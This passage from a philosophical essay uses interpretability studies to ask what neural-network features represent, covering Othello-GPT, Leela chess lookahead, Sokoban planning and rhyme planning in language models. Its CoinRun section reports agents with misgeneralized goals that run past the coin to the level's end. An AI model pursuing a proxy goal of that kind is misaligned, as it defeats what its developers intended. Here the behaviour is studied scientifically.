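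These inputs share no single string of letters or pattern of pixels. But translations of a name tend to appear near words with similar meanings, so the bridge's English and Japanese names both appear near words for San Francisco and fog. Captions connect photographs with the same words. The feature might therefore represent a *role in the training data*, meaning a characteristic set of neighbouring words and images. Such a role is a relation, and not obviously a disjunction, so Schulte's preference for the least disjunctive cause may not exclude it, just as it may not exclude the brightest region in view.

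To decide whether the feature represents the role or the bridge, we need cases in which one occurs without the other. A name that the network has never seen could appear in a story whose plot makes clear that it refers to the bridge. If the feature became active, the name's past co-occurrence with other words could not explain it, although the other words in the story still might. Dretske's kangaroo rat suggests another experiment, in which researchers teach the network a new language and see whether the same feature comes to respond to the bridge's name in it. A positive result would show that the feature can come to respond to new signs of the bridge through learning, but a critic could again reply that it comes to respond to whatever has the right role.

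Light from the bridge causes a photograph of it, whereas someone can write about the bridge anywhere and at any time. With text, the feature covaries with whether the text is *about* the bridge, which depends on the writer's intentions and the conventions of a language. This isn't circular, because the writer's thoughts don't depend on the network. But a covariation theory of such features explains how a network can inherit content from people, and the content of people's thoughts still needs a separate explanation.

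Researchers have found similar structure in separate language and vision models too. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that this similarity comes from overlap in the systems' data, goals and design, and that the systems need not be converging on one best description of reality. They point out that many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on overall shape. This difference is good evidence against complete convergence. It counts less against distal content, because captions and photographs depend on the same objects, which is one reason their statistics are similar.

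### Board positions in Othello

The board game Othello is a cleaner test because researchers know both the text and the position exactly. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and they flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network based on the language model GPT-2, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, without any picture or description of the board. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations.

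*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the result with a story in which someone overhears calls that nearly always name legal moves in an ongoing game, then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. A sceptic would want to move a seed and see whether the calls change. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test. They edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match that board.

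Constancy is exact in Othello, because different lists of moves can produce the same position. The openings d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 leave the same discs on the same squares, so a feature that responds alike to both is not tracking either particular list. However, being *a list of moves that leads to this position* is a property of the text, and the text has it whenever the game is in that position. The feature carries exactly the same information about the position and this property of the text, so a covariation theory cannot rank one above the other as its content. Causal theories face a further difficulty. A program generated many of the training games by choosing legal moves at random, so no physical board caused those lists, although the program had to keep a record of the position.

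Researchers were also unsure at first what the network encodes about each disc. Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to distinguish black from white accurately. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked if they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Suppose an activation is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If both colours and both turns are equally common, the activation carries 1 bit about whose disc it is and none about its colour. The network's activations as a whole carry information about both, since they also reveal whose turn it is. The mover's point of view has an advantage only in format, because linear probes can read whose disc it is more accurately than its colour.

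In the main retest, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy when using an unsupervised method to match what the models learned to the board, and high similarity between the board features of different models. This shows that the original finding was not peculiar to one network. It doesn't rule out that the features represent *a list of moves that leads to this position*, because seven models could agree on that content just as well.

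A better reason to prefer the board is that it explains the network's success. Which moves are legal depends on which discs are on which squares, so anyone who explains why the predictions are right has to describe the position, even if they call it a property of the text. On Shea's account, this makes the position a good candidate for the content. The case for a map is weaker, because co-occurrence rates explain much of the success at predicting coordinates.

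### A coin that was always in the same place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, with 10 points. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Any internal state therefore carried as much information about reaching the wall as about reaching the coin, and none about the coin being at the end.

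When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Random placement in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. In those levels, heading for the coin and heading for the wall earned different rewards, so training could favour one over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and also reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later collected coins placed anywhere. None of these agents' training levels had a coin near the start, so a condition that holds throughout training need not limit what an agent responds to afterwards.

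Each agent had a *critic*, which estimates future reward, and an *actor*, which chooses moves. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor moved the agent through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. So the critic's estimates tracked the wall while the actor's moves tracked a direction, although both had learned from the same rewards.

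Moving the coin may have revealed what the critic had represented all along. Nobody changed the weights between training and the test, so the disposition to respond to the wall already existed when training ended. The counterfactual criterion concerns dispositions of this kind, as does Dretske's test with water and rust.

On the other hand, the rewards had never favoured the wall over the coin. If a feature's function is whatever training favoured it for, the rewards did not determine whether its function was to respond to the wall or the coin, and the test shows only how the network extends what it learned to a new case. Neander could answer that training can only favour a sensitivity that exists, so if the critic was never sensitive to the coin, its function is to respond to the wall. I find this persuasive for the critic's internal features but not for its output, because training adjusted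 the output to match the reward. A high estimate at a wall without a coin is therefore wrong, whatever led to it.

Identifying the disposition also takes more than one test. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, as if colour mattered more to them than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the choice varied with the random seed that fixes a network's starting weights, and that it was clearly correlated with the network's preference between a red line and a green one. An apparent preference for shape came from the colour channel of the image that the network happened to use for detecting its goal.

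*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests whether the agents intended to get the coin by checking whether they would have behaved differently if getting it had been guaranteed anyway. An agent trained with the coin always at the end would still have run to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in varied positions did intend to get it, because it gives up the journey when the coin is right in front of it. This test identifies a goal without considering what the training rewards favoured, but it applies to a whole agent's behaviour and not to a single feature.

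Further training can change how an agent behaves when the coin is moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 56%. Another agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels, and got the coin in 65%. It turned back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. So for an artificial agent, the revisions on which Buckner bases content depend on which learning method the engineers use next.

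### Always-active features and regularities in the weights

A feature whose activation is the same on every input carries no information, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. A feature that is always active can still carry information if its strength varies between inputs.

A constant feature is hard to distinguish from a fact about the weights. Suppose it adds the same vector *cd* to every activation vector *x*, where *d* is its direction and *c* its strength. If the next step multiplies by a matrix of weights *W* and adds fixed numbers *b*, the result is

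W(x + cd) + b = Wx + (b + cWd).

The right-hand side describes a network without the feature but with different fixed numbers. The network could store any regularity in its weights just as well as in the feature. Many sparse autoencoders also add their own fixed vector when they reconstruct activations. That vector can absorb a constant contribution, which then never appears in the list of features.

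Removing a constant feature by setting its activation to zero can show whether the network relies on it. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs, another common method, changes nothing because the activation already equals that average.

We can test for a regularity in the weights only by imagining or carrying out different training, as with a controller trained under different gravity. If every CoinRun level had been a mirror image, the agents would presumably have learned to run left. The tendency to run right therefore depends on where the coin was in training, and it succeeds only if the coin is still there. But this may be only adaptation, like the fish's streamlined body, unless a separate part of the network stores the direction and other parts use it. Similarly, the rules of Othello never vary between games, so researchers cannot find them by probing for differences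 in activations between games. They would have to train a second network on a variant of the game and compare the two networks.

### What a feature's history can settle

Teleosemantic theories give a reason to examine how training produced a feature. Landau and Keren note that Shea's reply about Swampman is useful here because learning can give a network's states functions without biological evolution.

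In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) traced features through the training of the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of each model at seven training snapshots, and matched features between successive snapshots by how closely their activations correlated. Features that remained stable in at least four of the six snapshots after the start counted as *persistent carriers*. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger had 49. Most existed by step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models still predicted text poorly. Carriers tend to be active on many inputs, and include features for word structure and for words that organise a discourse.

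The researchers then removed all the carriers at once and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. They compared this with the rise after removing a similar number of features from two other groups. The table gives each increase in nats, a unit of information like the bit, with its 95% interval.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
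| Features of similar rank that did not persist | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The larger model gives better evidence that persistence matters, because the intervals for the first two groups overlap in the smaller one. Stecher and colleagues also report that carriers in the smaller model matter about 91 times as much as the bottom group, but this ratio means little because the bottom group's effect is indistinguishable from zero. They describe the removal in one place as setting activations to zero and in another as replacing them with an average. These two methods could give very different results for features that are nearly always active.

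Their most interesting result for theories of content is that what a carrier responds to was largely settled by step 1,000, while its direction, and so its effect on predictions, kept changing for most of training. Putting the early directions back into the finished models raised the error by 0.96 and 0.61 nats, about as much as removing the carriers. A carrier could therefore have content early in training under a theory like Neander's, which bases content on what a state responds to, but perhaps not until much later under Millikan's, which bases it on how the rest of the system uses the state.

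About a third of the eventual carriers were already weakly active before training began. This suits an etiological theory, on which a state that arose by chance acquires a function once selection preserves it. But we can't tell from this history what training preserved the carriers for. While a language model learns to predict text, its weights are adjusted only according to how well it predicts. If the model responds to the location of a town, it does so as a means of predicting words, so Neander's asymmetry between means and end seems to favour a textual content. Later training might change this. If people reward a model for true answers, a feature could persist because it tracked facts that they had checked.

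### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is an attempt to identify what a network's internal variables do by matching them to the variables of a simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task about two pairs of objects. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes whether the objects match in the first pair (B1) and in the second (B2), then checks whether B1 equals B2.

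In a small hand-built network, two units could have the activations max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects. Both activations are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Whether the two activations are equal therefore corresponds to B1.

Researchers test a proposed match by an *interchange intervention*, which copies part of the network's activations from one run into another. For example, if the input is two triangles followed by a square and a circle, the answer is no, because the first two objects are the same and the second two differ. They then replace the part that corresponds to B1 with its value from a run in which the first two objects differed. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change to yes. The match is better when a larger share of these interventions produces the predicted result.

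Single neurons and groups of neurons in trained networks often fail this test. For the task with two pairs, researchers found a match only after rotating the activation space so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions. They call the function that converts activations into new variables an *alignment map*, and a rotation is a simple linear example.

### Why unrestricted maps match everything

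*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that activations in each layer can lead to every output. These assumptions are plausible for language models, though they may not hold exactly.

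If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After an intervention, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The match between the network and the algorithm then depends on the map's calculations rather than on how the network solves the task.

Experiments showed that this can happen in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer for two of the three algorithms tested. They also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. For the third algorithm, their accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

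Another test used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned to predict the right name. Yet before any training, non-linear maps matched an algorithm for the task perfectly to all four models. Such a match can't show that a network represents the algorithm's variables, because an untrained network has learned nothing about names or gifts.

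### Constraining the maps

Two of the results point to a remedy. For the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. A map also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. They don't conclude that maps should always be linear, because some networks seem to encode information non-linearly. Allowing non-linear maps means balancing a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they know of no principled way to do so.

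Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child has learned the task using pairs with shapes and faces, and B2 really represents sameness, we should expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A map that works only for the inputs used to find it doesn't support such a prediction. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

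Linearity alone may not constrain the maps enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in a hypothesis. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less flexible, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that required more expressive maps.

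Even a good match may not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same two models, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable is. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition and would choose between decompositions by their usefulness for a given purpose. That is a reasonable way to choose an explanation, but if the choice also determined content, what a feature represents would depend on who was studying it.

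The disjunction problem also returns here. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. We can say that it implements the original algorithm imperfectly and has misrepresented the pair. We can also write a second algorithm that includes this exception, which the network implements perfectly, so it has made no error. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the original algorithm if it is simpler, or if the larger system tends to correct such answers. Both reasons are sensible, but neither comes from the correspondence between the algorithm and the network.

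Causal abstraction has a further limit for distal conditions. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents and use the algorithm to assign contents to the variables between them. In Othello, a variable for the board position and a variable for the class of move lists that lead to it would have the same values and the same effects, so every intervention would support both labels equally. Permanent conditions are even harder to test this way, because an interchange intervention copies a variable's value from another input, and if the value is the same for every input, the copy changes nothing.

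## Future states in trained networks

Researchers can vary a future condition from one input to the next, which they cannot do with a permanent condition. For example, two poems with different opening lines can end with different words, and two chess positions can lead to different moves. Researchers can also record all of a network's activations at one moment, let it continue, and see exactly what it writes or plays several steps later.

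### Probing for what comes later

A researcher can apply the time-shifted criterion experimentally by recording a language model's activations at one position in a text and training a probe to predict the token (a word or part of a word) k places later, with a separate probe for each k. For a game-playing network, the probe predicts a later move or board state. The probe's accuracy is used as a proxy for mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the activations consist of thousands of numbers.

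A probe's high accuracy is, on its own, weak evidence that a network represents a future state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many places ahead, although the task requires no planning. A probe can also learn to make the prediction itself instead of reading it off the activations. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as the same kind of probe trained on the present input alone or on the activations of an untrained network.

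By the data processing inequality, the activations cannot contain more information about the future than the input does, because the network computes them from the input. A powerful enough probe on the raw input would therefore always do at least as well as a probe on the activations. A small probe on the activations can still beat the baseline if they hold the information in a more usable format. Suppose a later word depends on whether two earlier binary digits are equal, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe on the digits can be right in at most three of the four cases. If the network has already computed whether the digits are equal, a linear probe on the activation that encodes the result can be right in all four. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, beating the baseline is therefore evidence at Level 2, where information has to be in a usable format.

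*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-J-6B, a language model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". The researchers took the activation vector at "in" from a single layer and tried to recover "York" from it. They used linear probes, and they also transplanted the vector into an unrelated prompt to see what the model then predicted. The most accurate method used a prompt of ten artificial tokens trained for this purpose. It matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

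That baseline is too weak to show planning. The vector at "in" can depend on all the earlier text, on average more than 500 tokens, and a table of pairs uses almost none of it. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly. In the transplant tests, they supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" as input when it predicted "York". Accuracy for the token after next ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. The experiment shows that one activation vector often carries information about more than the next token, but it doesn't show why.

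### Information that a network keeps for later

One possible reason lies in how training works. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation at each position can draw on activations from earlier positions. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position i to improve the prediction made there and also to improve later predictions. If ℓ_j is the error at position j, and θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the adjustment depends on

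∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, say that a network is *pre-caching* if it computes something for later use that does not help now. The sum over later positions encourages this. Under the rival explanation, *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps now, and the results happen to be useful later too. To compare the two, they trained "myopic" networks without the sum.

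The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. Each position contains a random number x. The correct answer is usually x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. The ordinary network computed it anyway, and its error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. The probes in this experiment need no separate baseline because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine from x alone.

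With ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had an error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could use only the current token had an error of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text did not depend on pre-caching. In the Pythia models, which have from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

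Lagged probes may not be detecting pre-caching, even in a larger model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of the language model Gemma 2. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that helped with the immediate next token. This fits the breadcrumbs explanation, since neighbouring words often depend on the same facts about a text, such as its topic.

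The lag curve also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a network's computation on the opening of a text into a small set of codes and measures the mutual information between those codes and each later token. The information fell steadily with distance in sequences generated by a formal grammar but stayed comparatively high in path-finding tasks. This makes sense because a wrong first step can make a destination unreachable, whereas local rules determine much of what comes next in a grammatical sequence.

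A theory based on function can distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs even when a probe cannot, because training favoured the pre-cached state for its later use. But a state can serve a later use without representing the future. In the artificial task, sin(10x) depends only on the present number, and because the numbers are independent, it carries no information about later ones. Similarly, a shopkeeper who files today's receipts for next year's tax return is preparing for the future, but the receipts record today's sales.

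### The best move and the move played

Chess seems to require states about the future, since a player has to consider what will happen after a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for such states in the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine combines a neural network with an explicit search through continuations, but they studied only the network, which receives one board position and rates the legal moves in a single pass. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares.

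Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. They count these as three moves. A probe that was given the activations after layer 12 and the square where the first move ended could predict where the third would end in 92% of the puzzles. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right in 15%.

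To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers changed one detail of each position, such as adding a piece, choosing changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for a single square with those from the changed position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they measured the effect of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons. The largest effect in each puzzle among the remaining 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

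They also found that one of Leela's attention heads, which move information between squares, often carried information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Deleting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Leela therefore uses something about h4 when it chooses g6, but it doesn't follow that the network represents a future move, because the present board already determines the best continuation. "The best third move is rook to h4" and "this is a board from which best play leads to rook h4" are true of the same positions, so no set of positions can show which of them the state represents. Neither description is really about the future, since both would remain true if the players abandoned the game.

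The move actually played lies in the future, and it can differ from the best one. If Black leaves the knight alone, the rook may never go to h4. Suppose that opponents depart from the best line in 30% of games, that the third move then always differs, and that the probe is equally accurate either way. A probe that is right about the best third move 92% of the time would then be right about the third move played only 64% of the time (0.92 × 0.7). This difference could not show up in the 22,500 puzzles, because each has a single best line and Leela finds its first move.

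Leela's mistakes are more informative. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles where the network "forgets" the right move, and argues that other learned preferences override the look-ahead. If so, the internal state can match the best line while Leela plays a different move. It would then be odd to call the state a false forecast of Leela's play, because the look-ahead found the right move and the failure came later.

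*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the result to board states up to seven moves ahead and reports that how far Leela looks ahead depends heavily on the position. It also finds evidence that the network considers several lines of play at once. As with the rat at a fork, most of the network's internal states for these lines would be false if each represented what will happen.

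A conditional content, such as *if the pawn takes the knight, the rook wins on h4*, avoids this problem. Several such conditionals can be true together, and the choice of g6 depends on their being true. Covariation cannot distinguish the conditional from the corresponding description of the board, but the conditional is preferable because it explains why g6 is a good move.

### Plans that bring about what they match

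In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Pushes often can't be undone, so a careless one can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game without a built-in model of how boxes move.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, the direction of the next push. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Unlike the best move in chess, these targets depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level. The smallest probes each took as input 32 activations at one square, and a baseline probe took what was visible on the same square.

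The probes on the network's activations did far better than the baseline, but the baseline was easy to beat because a square's own contents are a poor guide to where a box will go. When Bush and colleagues also gave the probes the eight neighbouring squares, the baseline improved a lot, while the probes on the network's activations hardly improved. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information at each square.

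In a further test, the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions improved over those rounds. The board had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's own processing. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one.

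Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives percentage success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

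| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the first layer's result for boxes is much less convincing than the rest. Overall, though, changing the states changed what the agent did over many later steps.

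These states match the future largely because they help to cause it, which makes them good candidates for directive states, with contents such as *push this box left*. But the interventions are also consistent with descriptive content, such as *the best route for this box goes left*. If the agent followed whatever route its states described as best, adding the vector would give it a false belief instead of a new aim, and it would take the same detour.

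One state might both direct a move and forecast it, as the command to raise an arm does. To plan a path for a second box, the agent has to account for where the first will be by then. If the path depends on the first box moving left, the state that directs that move also serves as a forecast for planning the path. Researchers could test this by blocking the first box without warning and checking whether the plan for the second box changes before the agent reaches it.

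### A rhyme word before its line

A poet writing a rhyming couplet can either choose the last word when they reach it or choose it early and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked which of these the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

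To trace how the model did this, the researchers trained a second network to stand in for parts of the first, with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. At the line break before the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then suppressed those two and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at different positions, and it changed the last word of the second line only when they did it at the line break.

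"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. Either the method missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. The published cases are also ones where the method worked well, which the paper estimates happens for about a quarter of prompts.

The feature at the line break may represent just *rabbit*, rather than *the next line will end in "rabbit"*. The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" itself in many kinds of text, including where someone has misspelled it. Hanna and Ameisen likewise report that the features they found seem simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning to use it. The feature's link to the future would then lie in when it is active and how the network uses it, much as a place cell can represent the same location as the rat's target or as its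 present position.

This resembles the reply that "rain tomorrow" is composed of simpler concepts, except that the network doesn't need a separate feature for "at the end of the next line". The position in the text where the feature is active can represent that.

A scan over lags would miss this because no fixed lag fits the feature. Across ordinary text, the feature presumably matches the word "rabbit" best where the word occurs, at a lag of zero. At the line break in the example, it matches a word seven words later, and in a poem with longer lines the lag would be nine or ten words. No fixed lag fits the hippocampal sweeps either, since they depend on a rat's usual speed.

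The feature for "habit" was also active, although the model did not write that word. The feature was wrong if its content was *the next line will end in "habit"*, but not if it only made "habit" a candidate for the ending.

### An article chosen for the noun to come

Hanna and Ameisen define a planned-word state as one that causes the model to produce a particular word at least two tokens later and to write a context in which that word fits, so an early sign of the word is not enough. They call these two conditions forward and backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a state for "Austin" may cause the model to write "Austin" later. It would not count as planning, because it probably does not cause the "is" in between, which is predictable without knowing the city.

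Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to select the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The largest model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always preferred "a".

In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Deleting them made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is the usual choice. Freezing all the other features made the effects much weaker, which suggests that the noun features promote "an" partly through features for choosing an article, rather than only directly.

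This is a clearer case of two contents than Sokoban. "An" is correct only if the next word begins with a vowel sound, so the choice of article relies on the coming noun as the leg muscles rely on the coming movement of the arm. The feature that guides this choice also helps to produce the noun. If someone prevented the model from writing "accountant" after "an", and it wrote "bookkeeper" instead, the feature would have failed as a directive, and as a forecast it would have led the model to choose the wrong article.

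The same models planned much less in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and found that the larger models rhymed more than half the time. These models often represented a rhyming word before the last word of the line, but seldom used it to choose the words leading up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ from these models, or the two studies may have examined different kinds of couplet.

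*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a simpler test of backward planning. The researchers steer a model towards a rhyme such as "-ight" and let it write the second line. They then remove the last word and have the model supply it again without the first line. If the words in the middle of the line already prepare for "light", the model will often choose a word with the same rhyme even though it no longer has a line to rhyme with. This measures the preparation without identifying a feature for "light".

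### Reading poems and writing them

During pretraining, a language model reads existing text. Suppose a poem's author decides to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". That decision shapes the first line, which activates the model's "rabbit" feature, and the decision also leads to the word "rabbit" a line later. The feature and the later word have a common cause, like the barometer and the storm, but the feature does not influence the word. When the model writes its own poem, however, the feature's activity leads to the word.

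The correlation can be the same whether the model is reading a finished poem or writing one. Suppose the feature is on at 20% of line breaks, and the next line ends in "rabbit" 60% of the time when it is on and 5% of the time when it is off. Then 16% of all lines end in "rabbit" (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). If a researcher switches the feature on at random line breaks while the model reads finished poems, 16% of the lines that follow still end in "rabbit", because the poems do not change. If she does so while the model writes, and the feature's influence explains the whole correlation, the proportion rises to 60%. The two garden boxes differed in the same way, but here one feature plays both roles without any change in the network's weights.

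The effect on the middle of the line does not show that the feature has become an aim, because a good forecast would have the same effect. If the author is heading for "rabbit", the words on the way will suit a rabbit, so a reader who expects "rabbit" should also expect those words. Suppose the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.4 as the last word. If "starving" comes next in 10% of lines that end in "rabbit" and 1% of those that end in "habit", its probability should be

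0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064.

If a researcher suppresses "rabbit" so that only "habit" remains, the probability should fall to 0.01. We should therefore expect backward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen define it, from a model that has learned only to predict people who plan.

Whether the feature's function changes when the model starts to write depends on why training kept the feature. If training rewarded only the prediction of existing text, it kept the feature because the feature matched words that other people had written. The feature still has that function when the model writes, but its causal role has changed because it now helps produce the words it matches. Its success is therefore self-fulfilling, as when a student's fear of failing makes her fail.

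Later training can also change the feature's function. If developers reward a model for whole poems it wrote itself, the feature helps earn the reward by bringing about a good rhyme. It can then persist because it produces the word, which on Shea's account would give it directive content. The feature could change from a forecast to a directive state while still matching the same words. To find out when this happened, researchers would need to know which rewards the model received and whether the feature contributed to them.

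### What interventions leave open

Interventions are the best evidence that a network uses a state, and probes can be a poor guide. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, at more than ten sizes, on rhyming couplets. In all three families, a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. Yet when they replaced activations with those from other runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. The other models apparently didn't use it at that point, even though it was present in a usable format.

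Different interventions can also give different results. *What's the plan?* reports that steering could change rhymes and answers to questions across many models. The two results need not conflict, because steering adds a vector, and the researchers could increase its size to make up for an imprecise direction. Steering shows that a model *can* respond to such a state. Replacing activations with others that the model itself produced comes closer to testing whether it normally does.

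A failure to find planning may only reflect the choice of feature. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeats Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on open models, points out that its search finds features that lead the model to write a rhyme word. The search can detect a plan only if the model expresses it through such features. It could miss planning that uses a general feature for a rhyming sound.

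A positive result can still be consistent with several possible contents, as it was for the board positions in Othello. The interventions on Leela and on the Sokoban agent each fit two interpretations equally well.

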